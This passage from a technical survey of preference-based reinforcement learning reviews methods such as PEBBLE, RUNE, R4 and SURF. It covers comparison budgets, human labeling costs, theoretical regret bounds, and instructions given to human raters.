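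The robot-arm tasks from Meta-World needed far more feedback. PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward on all six tasks and outperformed Preference PPO, but with budgets of 2,500 to 50,000 comparisons. The figure of 1,400 therefore applies to walking and running, and is a poor guide to how many comparisons an arm needs to learn to sweep an object into a hole.

### Behaviours that people taught with PEBBLE

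Lee and colleagues also answered questions themselves to teach behaviours for which the benchmarks have no reward. They compared one-second clips and spent at most an hour on each behaviour:

- A cart learned to swing a pole round with 50 comparisons.
- Hopper learned a backflip with 50 comparisons.
- Quadruped learned to wave a front leg with 200 comparisons.

The people giving feedback could also control details of the behavior, such as which leg Quadruped waved. This suggests that their answers determined what the robot learned, since exploration alone would not reliably produce the variation they wanted.

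The 2017 backflip took 18 times as many comparisons as PEBBLE's flips, but that ratio is a poor estimate of PEBBLE's advantage because nobody measured both sets of flips by the same standard. Some of the reduction may come from knowing better which clips to reward.

Lee and colleagues also found a flaw in a benchmark's reward for its Walker task. An agent trained on that reward achieved the maximum score while walking on only one leg. With 200 human comparisons, they trained the agent to walk more naturally, using both legs.

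This example shows a limit of tests with simulated teachers. A teacher simulated from the written reward would not have corrected the one-legged walk. On the benchmark, the agent trained with human feedback could at best tie with the agent it was meant to improve on. The result is a single demonstration by people who already knew about the flaw, so it does not show how often ordinary users would notice and correct such behaviour.

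### Starting from demonstrations

Exploration can produce varied clips but may never reach the parts of a task that matter. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, a player has to complete a long sequence of precise moves before scoring any points. A person can use demonstrations to show the agent where to go.

Ibarz and colleagues started with three to nine recorded episodes per game from an expert game tester. The agent first learned to imitate these demonstrations, using a loss that pushes the estimated value of the demonstrated action above the values of the alternatives. The first 500 comparisons used clips from this imitating policy. After fitting the reward model, the researchers trained the agent on the demonstrations again, this time with the learned rewards. The demonstrations stayed in the replay buffer permanently, while newer steps replaced the agent's older experience.

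Agents trained with demonstrations and about 1,000 comparisons from a simulated teacher did better than pure imitation in seven of nine games. In the exploration games Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents without demonstrations made no progress. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

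Demonstrations can also lower an agent's score, as they did in Enduro. The tester who provided them averaged 641 points, while an agent that learned from 6,800 comparisons without demonstrations scored about 1,600. Gradually removing the imitation loss during training helped in Enduro but hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so whether to remove it depends on how good the demonstrator is and how hard the game is to explore.

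The program can also turn demonstrations into comparisons without asking anyone. Ibarz and colleagues paired clips from the initial policy with clips from the recordings and marked the recordings as better. This gave 1,000 extra labels alongside the 500 human questions and helped in the games that were hardest to explore. It reduced performance in Breakout, where the tester had not used the best strategy of tunneling through the wall and bouncing the ball behind it.

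### One demonstration as a starting estimate

For methods with hand-built features, a demonstration can narrow down the weights before the first question. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, begin with the same reward as Sadigh and colleagues, a weighted sum of features. They then multiply the probability of each weight vector w by

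$$e^{\beta\, w \cdot \Phi(\xi_D)}$$

Here Φ(ξ<sub>D</sub>) denotes the features of the demonstrated trajectory, and β is how closely the demonstration is expected to follow the person's real preferences. If β is 1 and the demonstration scores 2 under one weight vector and 0 under another, the probability of the first vector relative to the second increases by a factor of about 7.4. The formula is only a rough guide because it ignores how well other trajectories would score under the same weights.

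In simulation, one demonstration and 10 questions estimated the weights as well as 30 questions alone on a driving task. The same combination matched 35 questions on a lunar-landing task and 20 on a task where a robot arm reaches for a goal. On the arm task, three demonstrations gave a worse estimate than one. Good demonstrations are hard to give there, and several poor ones can lead the program to assign high probability to the wrong weights.

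Palan and colleagues also asked 15 people to train a physical Fetch robot to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Each person tried one system that learned from five demonstrations and another that learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Participants significantly preferred the second system and rated the robot it trained as better at the task. Several found the robot hard to steer by keyboard, which helps explain why learning from demonstrations alone worked badly.

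The study shows that comparisons can improve on demonstrations. It does not test whether demonstrations can improve on comparisons, because nobody trained the robot with comparisons alone. Participants did not find the combined system significantly easier to use, and some complained about the roughly 45-second wait for each question.

### Exploring where the reward models disagree

PEBBLE explores before it knows anything about the task. RUNE, which Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, added to PEBBLE, also encourages exploration later, in places where the answers so far leave the reward unclear. The agent trains on

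$$r_t = \bar r(s_t, a_t) + \beta_t\, \sigma_r(s_t, a_t)$$

where r̄ is the average prediction of three reward models and σ<sub>r</sub> is their standard deviation. The weight β<sub>t</sub> starts at 0.05 and decays during training, so the agent gradually concentrates on the reward itself.

If the three models score a step at 0.5, 0.1 and −0.3, their average is 0.1 and the bonus is about 0.02. All predictions lie between −1 and 1, so even strong disagreement adds only about 0.05 per step. The bonus can decide between actions with similar scores, but it rarely makes the agent choose an action that all three models score badly. When the program refits the models, it recalculates the average and the bonus for the whole buffer.

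Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on seven Meta-World tasks with a simulated teacher that never errs. The table gives the average success rate over five runs at the smaller of two budgets, with the standard deviation:

| Task | Comparisons | Without RUNE | With RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.90 ± 0.14 |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 0.64 ± 0.45 | 0.80 ± 0.40 |
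| Door Open | 2,000 | 0.90 ± 0.20 | 1.00 ± 0 |
| Door Close | 500 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0 |
| Window Close | 500 | 0.86 ± 0.28 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Button Press (on-policy) | 10,000 | 0.35 ± 0.31 | 0.51 ± 0.27 |

RUNE did better in every row and never did worse at either budget. The sizes of the gains are much less certain. Five runs with four complete successes and one complete failure would give 0.80 ± 0.40, so the whole gain on Door Close could come from a single run. Liang and colleagues also tuned the exploration methods and reported their best results, while PEBBLE kept its original settings.

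Later evidence suggests that the bonus may add little to a system that already explores well. In UBP2, the planning method of Nabail and colleagues, removing reward uncertainty from the planning score barely changed the average success rate.

### Judging the reward model by what the agent learns from it

The methods so far fit the reward model only to people's answers. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Reward-Net*, also adjust it according to its effect on the Q-function. They reason that if a reward is useful for training, the Q-function that learns from it should assign higher values to the clips people preferred. They therefore predict answers directly from the Q-function:

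$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{Q(s_A,\, a_A)}}{e^{Q(s_A,\, a_A)} + e^{Q(s_B,\, a_B)}}$$

Here s<sub>A</sub> and a<sub>A</sub> are the first state and action in clip A, and likewise for B.

At regular intervals, the program copies the Q-function and trains the copy for one step on the current rewards. It checks how well the copy predicts the stored comparisons, then calculates what small change to the reward model would have improved those predictions. It makes that change, then updates the real Q-function and the policy. The program also continues to fit the reward model to the answers in the usual way.

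The extra signal is only approximate, because the person judges what happened in the clip, whereas the Q-function estimates the return the current policy would get from the clip's first step onwards, including after the point where the clip ends. If two clips start with the same state and action but one ends in a fall, the Q-function gives them equal values. This mismatch may be why the method still needs the ordinary loss.

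Liu and colleagues built their method on top of PEBBLE and ran it ten times on each of nine tasks with a simulated teacher. The method outperformed PEBBLE when comparisons were scarce, for example with 100 on Walker and 1,000 on opening a door. When they varied the number of comparisons on these two tasks from 100 to 2,000, the gap between the methods narrowed as the number grew. The extra calculation is therefore most useful when the number of human answers is the main constraint.

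Its effect on the Q-function was small. On the door task, the mean squared error of the value estimates fell from 0.52 to 0.48, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.06. The evidence that behaviour improved is stronger than the evidence that more accurate values caused the improvement.

### Algorithms since 2025

UBP2 uses the agent's experience to learn a model of the environment. The agent can then evaluate sequences of actions it has never tried, whereas a replay buffer only lets it learn again from steps it has taken. The model predicts only what happens next, so it does not become outdated when people's answers change the reward. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* reports that learned models also greatly reduce the amount of interaction needed with the environment, which matters most on physical robots.

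*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) uses ratings instead of comparisons as feedback. In its method, R4, people watch one behaviour at a time and rate it, for example as bad, neutral or good. Ratings can show that two behaviours are both bad, whereas a comparison shows at most which is less bad.

To fit the reward model, R4 draws one trajectory from each rating class and ranks them by predicted total reward. The loss is the average squared difference between these ranks and the ratings. Suppose the ratings are 0, 1 and 2, and the reward model puts the last two trajectories in the wrong order. The ranks are then 0, 2 and 1, and the loss is (0 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. R4 uses a smooth approximation of the ranks because ordinary ranks change in jumps and so provide no gradient for training.

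R4 also allows for a rater's standards to change as the agent improves. Early in training, it uses several classes to distinguish between poor behaviours. Once better behaviour appears, it merges these classes into one low class and adds new ones at the top. It draws its questions from the 50 most recent trajectories, which keeps them close to what the current policy does.

Kharyal and colleagues report that R4 matched or outperformed existing methods based on ratings and comparisons on simulated robots from OpenAI Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite, the source of PEBBLE's walking tasks. UBP2's results come from Meta-World, so the published results do not show whether R4 or UBP2 is stronger. R4's online tests used simulated ratings. R4's theoretical guarantee, that its loss selects exactly the reward functions consistent with the ratings, assumes that raters make no mistakes.

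## Planning the number of comparisons

Before training an agent from comparisons, a team has to estimate how many it will need, because that number determines how many hours of people's time to pay for. Published experiments have used between 10 and 50,000 comparisons. The best starting point for the estimate is usually a published experiment that resembles the planned one.

### Published budgets

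The table covers simulated robots, Atari games, a physical robot and rewards built from features, and ends with work from 2026. One row comes from *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023), which extends the Gaussian process method of 2020. A dash marks an entry that does not apply or has no clear figure.

| Method | Task | Comparisons | Answers from | Clip length | Human time | Environment steps | Result |
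|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadigh and colleagues | Simulated driving, 5 features | 10 per person | People | 5 steps | — | — | People preferred the learned trajectory to altered ones |
| Bıyık and colleagues | Driving, tossing and swimming, 2 to 10 features | Up to 200 | Simulated teacher | Whole trajectory | — | — | Chosen questions did better than random ones |
| Christiano and colleagues | Eight simulated robots | 700 | People | 1.5 seconds | 35 to 58 minutes | — | Nearly matched training on the true reward |
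| Christiano and colleagues | Hopper backflip | 900 | Researchers | 1 to 2 seconds | Under an hour | About 70 simulated hours | Repeated flips |
| Lee and colleagues | Walker, Cheetah, Quadruped | 1,400 | Simulated teacher | — | — | 200,000 to 400,000 before questions ran out | Matched training on the true reward |
| Lee and colleagues | Pole swing, backflip, leg wave | 50 to 200 | Researchers | 1 second | At most an hour | — | Behaviours shown on video |
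| Lee and colleagues | Six robot-arm tasks | 2,500 to 50,000 | Simulated teacher | — | — | — | Matched training on the true reward |
| Christiano and colleagues | Seven Atari games | 5,500 | People | 1.7 seconds | About 5 hours | 50 million | Good in some games, failed in Qbert |
| Palan and colleagues | Physical arm reaching for a goal | 15 and one demonstration | People | Whole trajectory | About 11 minutes of waiting | — | People preferred it to learning from five demonstrations |
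| Nabail and colleagues | Ten robot-arm tasks | 500 to 10,000 | Simulated teacher | 10 steps | — | 1 million | Success averaged over training: 30% to 98% |
| Kharyal and colleagues | Reacher and Hopper, from recordings | 100 ratings per task | People | — | — | — | Learned faster than an earlier rating method |

The larger budgets mostly come from simulated teachers, so they need converting before they are used to plan human labeling. In the 2017 robot experiments, a human answer could be worth as little as half a simulated one, so doubling a simulated budget is a sensible precaution. A robot-arm task that took 2,500 simulated comparisons might need 2,500 to 5,000 human ones, or about 2 to 7 hours of work at 3 to 5 seconds each.

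Budgets also vary a great deal between tasks for the same robot, so a budget for "a robot arm" is of little use unless it also specifies the task. Nabail and colleagues allowed 500 comparisons for closing a door and 10,000 for hammering a nail. The success rate averaged over training was still only 30% for the hammer task, compared with 98% for the door.

### From comparisons to hours and money

The contractors in the 2017 experiments took 3 to 5 seconds to answer an average question. For 700 comparisons, this gives

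$$700 \times 3 = 2{,}100 \text{ seconds} \approx 35 \text{ minutes}, \qquad 700 \times 5 = 3{,}500 \text{ seconds} \approx 58 \text{ minutes}$$

At the same speed, 5,500 Atari comparisons would take between 4.6 and 7.6 hours. Christiano and colleagues report a maximum of 5 hours for any experiment, so the Atari contractors probably worked near the fast end of the range.

The 5,500 pairs of clips compared in these hours contain 275,000 steps, or about 0.55% of the 50 million steps the agent takes in an Atari run.

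Shortening the clips saves less time than one might expect, because people needed a while to understand what was happening even in a very short clip. For longer clips, the time grew roughly in proportion to the length. Longer clips were more helpful per comparison but less helpful per frame. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for the shortest clip for which response time depended on viewing time rather than on the time people needed to get oriented.

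"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also estimates the cost of training an Atari agent. Providing 5,000 labels took about 5 hours, or about $36 of labour at the US minimum wage. Computing cost about $25, based on about a day of training on a rented machine with 16 processors and one Nvidia K80 graphics card, at about $700 a month. Halving the number of labels would have reduced the total from $61 to $43. The paper concludes that further savings in labels were already bringing diminishing returns, because computing cost about as much as labour.

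That conclusion is out of date. Computing has become much cheaper, while a person still needs a few seconds to watch two clips. Newer agents also learn from less experience. UBP2, the planning method of Nabail and colleagues, trained for 1 million steps on part of a modern graphics card. Each of those steps takes more computation, though, because the agent evaluates about 3,000 imagined action sequences before every action while it is still collecting comparisons.

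The 2017 labour figure was also a minimum because it excluded recruiting and instructing people, and the time they spent waiting for clips. At $20 an hour, the same 5 hours would cost $100, four times the original computing cost.

Repeating an experiment multiplies the number of comparisons it needs. Nabail and colleagues ran each of their ten tasks 10 or 15 times, using about 365,000 simulated comparisons for their main results. People would need roughly 300 to 500 hours to answer them. This helps explain why the 2017 results with human feedback came from single runs and why simulated teachers are so common. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review which found that, of the algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024, fewer than half had been tested with people other than the researchers themselves.

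### How much one answer can reveal

A comparison with two possible answers carries at most one bit of information, the amount needed to decide between two equally likely possibilities. It carries less if the program could already predict the answer, or if the person sometimes makes mistakes. If a person picks the wrong clip with probability e, whatever the pair, one answer reveals at most

$$1 + e\log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

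bits about which clip is really better:

| Wrong answers | Most information per answer | Answers needed per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 1 |
| 5% | 0.71 bits | 1.4 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 1.9 |
| 20% | 0.28 bits | 3.6 |

Christiano and colleagues allow for 10% of answers being random. Half of those are right by chance, so the 5% row corresponds to their assumption. An error rate of 10% would nearly double the number of comparisons needed, although choosing easier pairs can offset some of the increase.

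A rating can convey more information than a comparison. A choice among four classes conveys up to 2 bits, and a choice among twelve up to 3.6. The eight participants in the study by Kharyal and colleagues used between 4 and 12 classes, but some put only a single trajectory in certain classes, so those participants' ratings conveyed less than the maximum. A rating also requires watching one clip instead of two, so 1,000 ratings involve half as much viewing as 1,000 comparisons of equally long clips. Equal counts are therefore a poor basis for comparing the two methods.

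### What else determines the number

**The complexity of the reward.** A reward with five unknown weights has only five numbers to learn. A neural network with 20 inputs and two layers of 64 units has about 5,600, and 700 answers provide at most 700 bits, far too few to determine each number separately. Learning still works because many settings of the network rank behaviour in nearly the same way, and the penalty on large weights favours some of these settings over others.

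Bıyık and colleagues write that neural-network rewards typically need tens of thousands of comparisons. That estimate fits the most demanding of PEBBLE's robot-arm tasks, but the budgets for walking and running robots in the table show that it is too high as a general rule.

Their experiments show that the number of inputs affects how many questions the Gaussian process needs. For the swimming robot, they used ten averages of states and actions as features instead of designing a few useful ones. When the true reward was linear, the Gaussian process was still behind a linear model after 200 questions, although it was still improving. In the other tasks, which had two to four features, it matched the linear model. The more flexible model is worth the extra questions only if a linear model can't represent the person's preferences.

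A person who wants only the best trajectory for one fixed situation does not need a reward that ranks all the bad ones. Bıyık and colleagues adapted their method to this narrower goal by including the current best guess in every question and searching for the most informative trajectory to compare it with. In simulations with 50 runs per task, this version came closest to the best trajectory when very few answers were available. The original version, which tries to learn the whole reward, could overtake it only after many questions and took much longer to compute them. However, the reward learned by the adapted version may be a poor guide if the situation changes.

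If an untrained robot does little except twitch, comparing clips of it yields few useful distinctions, and the 2017 schedule uses a quarter of its comparisons on such clips. PEBBLE's exploration period and the demonstrations used by Ibarz and colleagues both improve these first clips.

A policy needs more comparisons the further it moves during training, because an agent that keeps discovering new behaviour keeps leaving the region that earlier answers cover. Under the 2017 schedule, extending a robot's run from 14 to 30 million frames would require another 175 comparisons, even if nothing else about the task changed.

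The timing of comparisons can matter as much as their number. With the settings that Nabail and colleagues list, the program requests 12 comparisons roughly every 2,500 steps when it learns to close a door. It would use up its 500 comparisons after roughly 105,000 steps, about a tenth of the training run. For the hammer task, where it requests 50 at a time, the budget would last about half the run. Once the budget runs out, the agent keeps training on a reward model that receives no further corrections. It is safer to keep some comparisons in reserve in case the agent later finds a behaviour that the reward model scores wrongly.

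### Extra training examples from the same answers

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) adds two techniques to PEBBLE. One is pseudo-labelling, in which the reward model predicts which clip the person would prefer in pairs that nobody has judged. If the predicted probability exceeds a high threshold, the program trains on the prediction as if it were the person's answer.

If the threshold is 0.99, a pair with a prediction of 0.995 becomes an extra label, but a pair with a prediction of 0.8 does not. The loss on the extra label is only −ln 0.995, or about 0.005, so a single one changes the model very little. Extra labels are useful in large numbers, and the unjudged clips they require take almost no effort to produce. Together, these labels make later updates less likely to reverse well-founded predictions.

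The other technique is to crop the clips. If a person prefers one 60-step clip to another, the program can cut a 50-step window from each and keep the same answer. The window fits at 11 positions in each clip, so one comparison gives 121 pairs of windows. The two windows in a pair must be the same length, just as whole clips must.

Park and colleagues tested SURF with simulated teachers and found that it performed better than PEBBLE with the same number of answers. This shows a saving on those tasks but does not give a fixed ratio for planning. In an independent test, Kharyal and colleagues compared their rating method with SURF and three other methods, but they did not measure how many answers SURF saved.

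Neither pseudo-labelling nor cropping obtains new information from the person. If the reward model is confidently wrong, pseudo-labels reinforce the mistake. This can happen when a simulated robot has learned to exploit the reward model, because it will produce many confidently scored clips. Cropping can remove the part of a clip that explains the person's answer. If the robot in one clip falls during the last five steps, most of the cropped windows will show it walking well but will still be labelled as the worse of the two.

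### Reward models that start with some knowledge

Because a new task often resembles earlier ones, *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) trains a reward model on comparisons from a family of related tasks before the person answers any questions. It uses meta-learning to look for starting weights that a few training steps can adapt to any task in the family. A model trained to score opening a window and closing a drawer already responds to the positions of the gripper and the object, so the person's answers mainly have to specify the new goal.

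Hejna and Sadigh report that this reduced the feedback needed during training on Meta-World tasks by a factor of 20. They also used the method on a physical robot arm.

The factor of 20 does not include the comparisons from earlier tasks. A program can answer these with almost no human effort if the earlier tasks have written rewards. But suppose people had to answer them, at 2,000 answers for each of ten earlier tasks, and pre-training then reduced the answers needed for a new task from 2,000 to 100. Each new task would save 1,900 answers, so the total saved would exceed the initial 20,000 only with the eleventh new task. The saving also depends on the new task resembling the old ones. If it differs in an important way, the model may start out confidently predicting the wrong preferences, and the reduced number of answers may not be enough to correct it.

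A reward model can also learn from the agent's own experience. It needs to recognise, for example, that two different leg positions both belong to a steady walk. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, teach it such relationships by training part of the network to predict what happens after each action. This training uses unlabelled experience, so it takes no human time. People's answers then adjust a network that already represents how the robot moves.

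On Quadruped, Walker and Cheetah, they report that 50 labels gave the same performance as existing methods reached with 500. The risk is that the features useful for predicting movement may not be the ones the person cares about. A small scratch on a table hardly affects where the robot arm goes next, so training does little to make the network represent it, even if the main goal of the task is to avoid scratches.

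These tenfold and twentyfold reductions probably do not multiply to bring 2,000 comparisons down to 10. With both methods, the reward model learns some of the same things about how robots and objects move, and each method was measured against a baseline without the other.

Savings may also shrink when the inputs change. When Nabail and colleagues gave UBP2 camera images instead of exact positions, it still outperformed earlier methods on Walker but did worse than one of them on Cheetah.

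### Answers from vision-language models

A vision-language model can make the comparisons in a person's place. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives the model a written description of the task and two images of the agent's behaviour, and the model picks the image that better matches the description. The method then fits a reward model to these answers in the usual way.

People and the model can also split the comparisons. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) keeps the model's answers where they seem reliable and passes uncertain pairs to a person. On Meta-World tasks, it reached success rates similar to or better than those of existing methods while using as few as half the human answers.

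A model's labeling mistakes tend to be systematic. More answers average out the errors when a person occasionally presses the wrong key, but if a model consistently picks images in which the gripper hides the object, more answers only reinforce the wrong rule in the reward model. A single image also shows no movement, so it cannot be used to distinguish a steady walk from the start of a fall.

The written description also limits the method, because the model can judge only what the description conveys. Before relying on the model's answers, a team should have people judge a random sample of the same pairs, including some on which the model seemed confident, and should budget for those comparisons.

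### Regret and query complexity

Theorists have tried to prove how many comparisons an algorithm needs. They usually measure this in one of two ways. **Query complexity** is the number of questions needed to find a policy whose expected reward is within some small distance of the best possible. **Regret** adds up what the agent loses while it is still learning. In each round, the learner runs two policies from the same starting state and receives one answer. With V* for the value of the best policy, and V and V′ for the values of the two policies in round k, the regret after K rounds is

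$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[V^{*} - \frac{V_k + V'_k}{2}\right]$$

If the best policy is worth 10 and the two policies being compared are worth 7 and 9, the round adds 2 to the regret. An algorithm that never improves keeps adding the same amount each round. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round approaches zero.

Suppose the total regret over K rounds is at most 10√K. The average loss per round is then at most 10/√K, which is 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.05 after 40,000. With a bound of this form, halving the limit on average loss takes four times as many rounds.

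### What the bounds guarantee

*Dueling RL* (Saha, Pacchiano and Lee, 2023) proves that regret can grow roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, even though the learner receives only one bit per pair of trajectories. The proof assumes that a trajectory's reward is a weighted sum of known features and that answers follow a logistic model. The learner keeps every policy that could still be the best and runs the two whose comparison is most uncertain. The basic version also assumes that the learner knows how actions change the state. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) points out that the algorithm must search a large class of policies and that it is unclear how to do this in practice.

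*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) shows that ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can learn from human preferences through an interface that converts comparisons into rewards. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory, the interface has a person compare that trajectory with a fixed reference several times. It then estimates the difference in reward from the proportion of comparisons the trajectory wins. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a trajectory that wins 73% of the time has a reward about 1 higher than the reference. If earlier answers determine the reward closely enough, the interface supplies it without asking the person again.

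The number of comparisons depends on how complex the reward is, not on how much experience the reinforcement learning algorithm needs. This supports learning a reward model in practice. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then train on the model's rewards, as long as it tolerates small errors in them.

The repeated questions are harder to use with real people. Estimating a proportion near 73% to within 5 percentage points takes about 300 independent answers. A person who sees the same two clips 300 times will probably give the same answer every time, so the answers show which clip is better but not by how much.

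*Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) addresses the computing problem. Many algorithms explore by adding a bonus for unfamiliar behaviour. With one answer per trajectory, the right bonus depends on the whole trajectory, and the agent's actions have uncertain outcomes. Wu and Sun's algorithm instead adds random noise to the estimated reward, with more noise where past comparisons provide little information, then plans as if the noisy reward were correct. The noise sometimes raises the estimated reward of an unfamiliar behaviour enough that the agent tries it.

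The algorithm requests a comparison between a pair only when the uncertainty about that pair is high enough, so it can accept some added regret in exchange for fewer questions. According to Pavlovic and colleagues, it was the first computationally efficient algorithm for this kind of feedback in linear environments, where the rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features.

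### The 2026 result for kernel models

Pavlovic and colleagues replace the linear assumption with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two situations are, as in the Gaussian process method for robot rewards. Their algorithm, PROSTO, allows rewards and transitions to be nonlinear if they are smooth in the sense the kernel defines. At the start of each round, it fits a reward function to all past answers, penalizing complicated functions. It then adds a different random function to this estimate for each of two policies, runs both policies and collects one answer.

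They prove that the regret is sublinear for every kernel in the Matérn family, a widely used group with an adjustable smoothness ν. Apart from constants and logarithms, it grows no faster than

$$K^{\,1-\frac{(\beta-1)^2}{2\beta(\beta+1)}}, \qquad \beta = \frac{2\nu}{d} + 1$$

where d is the number of quantities that describe the state and action. This is an important result in principle, because it shows that one bit per round is enough to approach the best policy in a broad class of environments.

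The average loss can shrink slowly as the number of comparisons, K, grows. With a smoothness of 2.5 and five quantities, β is 2 and the loss shrinks in proportion to K^(−1/12), so halving it takes 2¹², or 4,096, times as many comparisons. With the same smoothness and 20 quantities, β is 1.25, the exponent is −1/90, and halving the loss takes about 10²⁷ times as many. A simulated robot can easily have 20 such quantities, counting joint angles, speeds and motor forces.

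These figures describe the guarantee, and the algorithm may do much better on a particular task. Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether a better bound is possible.

### Why the bounds do not set practical budgets

Most of these bounds cover the worst environment that satisfies the assumptions, but a budget only has to cover one task. Real tasks are often easier because many rewards lead to good behaviour, and the agent needs to find only one of them.

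The bounds also include constants that can be enormous. One factor in the result of Pavlovic and colleagues reflects how little information a comparison provides when one trajectory is much better than the other, since a person will almost always choose the better one whatever the exact gap. This factor is about 22,000 if summed rewards can differ by up to 10, and about 72 billion if they can differ by up to 25. Practical programs avoid much of the problem by using short clips and pairs whose outcome is uncertain.

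Except for some results that cover more general preferences, the proofs also require people's answers to follow a known formula, with errors that are independent from one question to the next. Two contractors with different standards would violate this, as would one person whose standards change during the session. Theorists also assume that the true reward belongs to the class of functions the learner considers, which nobody can check when the reward exists only in someone's head.

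Even a bound for a practical system may measure something other than human effort. Nabail and colleagues prove that the regret of an idealised UBP2 is sublinear in the number of episodes the agent experiences. The proof assumes Gaussian processes with reliable uncertainty estimates and a planner that always finds the best plan, while the actual program uses ensembles of neural networks and an approximate search. The proof also assumes the accuracy of the learned reward instead of deriving it from a number of comparisons, so the bound can't be used to calculate how many more questions a person would have to answer if the number of episodes doubled.

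A small pilot gives better guidance than any of these formulas. A team can collect a few hundred comparisons on its own task, fit the reward model to increasing shares of them, and measure how well each version predicts held-out comparisons. If accuracy is still rising at the largest share, more comparisons are probably needed. A plateau is weaker evidence that there are enough, because the pilot covers only an early policy's behaviour, and the agent will later do things that none of the pilot clips showed.

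## Collecting judgments from real people

When a team estimates how many comparisons to collect, it assumes that people's answers will be about as good as those in earlier experiments. The quality of the answers depends partly on the people, but also on how the team words the question and how the program treats wrong answers.

### Instructions and answer buttons

Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to pick the clip "in which better things happen". People could interpret that differently, so the instructions also covered some ambiguous cases. If an Atari clip began after the player's character had died, contractors had to treat it as average play, but if the clip might include even one frame of the death, they had to call it definitely bad. The instructions also indicated roughly how much different events should count. In BeamRider, shooting an enemy ship was "good" and getting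 shot was "very bad", so a clip with one of each should lose to a clip in which nothing happens.

Contractors who have no preference need separate buttons for "tie" and "can't tell", because the program uses ties and discards "can't tell" answers. Under the instructions for Pendulum, they should choose a tie if the pole has fallen over in both clips. If the cart has left the screen, they often can't tell which clip is better. Pressing "tie" in that case would teach the reward model that whatever happened out of view was as good as the other clip. As an exception, the instructions say to prefer a clip where the pole is visible and still up over one where it is out of view.

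On Atari, contractors also had to give as few "can't tell" answers as possible, presumably because each one takes time and produces no label. Every answer had its own arrow key, which helps when people answer every few seconds.

### How long a clip should last

Christiano and colleagues settled on clips of one to two seconds as a compromise, since longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. They tried single frames on the simulated robots and estimated that these would require significantly more comparisons to get the same results. They did not run this test on Atari, where the reward model needs several consecutive frames as input, but they noticed that people often found longer clips of the games easier to compare because of the added context.

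Lee and colleagues used clips of 50 steps for walking and running robots and 10 steps for robot arms. In their test on Quadruped, longer clips worked better than single steps. That test used a simulated teacher, which answers instantly whatever the clip length, so it measured the value of each answer without accounting for the time a person would need. A team can measure that time by having a few people judge clips of several lengths. A good choice is the length at which answering time begins to grow in proportion to the clip.

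### Comparisons, scores and ratings

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips rather than score each one with a number, because they found that consistent comparisons were much easier to give than consistent scores, especially for clips of robots. Someone who scores a clumsy walk 7 out of 10 early in training may score the same walk 4 after seeing a good one, but will still prefer the good one.

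They also tested whether perfectly consistent scores would work better than comparisons. A simulated teacher gave the exact total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that number by minimising the squared error. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, even though exact scores contain more information. Two exact scores show which clip won and also by how much.

This is probably because the rewards varied widely in size, which makes exact totals hard to predict. If a clip's total is 500 and the model predicts 450, the squared error is 2,500. If the model predicts 3 for a clip worth 1, the squared error is only 4, although this mistake could reverse the order of two ordinary clips. In Atari, Christiano and colleagues limited each reward to between −1 and 1, so the model mostly had to predict whether a reward was positive or negative. Scores and comparisons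 then gave significantly different results from game to game, and neither was consistently better.

Ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" avoid exact numbers but still judge each clip on its own. Kharyal and colleagues tested their rating method, R4, online against four other methods, giving each the same number of labels. R4 learned significantly faster than all four on three of six simulated tasks, and ended with higher rewards on four tasks. Three of the other methods learned from comparisons, which take twice as much viewing per label, so the equal count favoured them. But a program calculated the ratings from the true reward, and real people may be less consistent.

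Kharyal and colleagues also asked eight people to rate recordings of two simulated robots. The participants often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar true rewards, yet agents trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings. Participants found the task easy, reporting an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. None of them compared pairs, so the study does not show whether rating is easier than comparing. Kharyal and colleagues cite earlier work in which people found ratings less tiring, and other work in which comparisons became more useful when people also said how strong their preference was.

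### Six simulated teachers

Because it takes so long to test each new algorithm on people, *B-Pref* provides simulated teachers with different human weaknesses. A teacher adds up the true rewards r<sub>t</sub> in a clip of H steps, possibly giving more weight to later steps, and chooses between the two totals at random:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\beta S_A}}{e^{\beta S_A} + e^{\beta S_B}}, \qquad S = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

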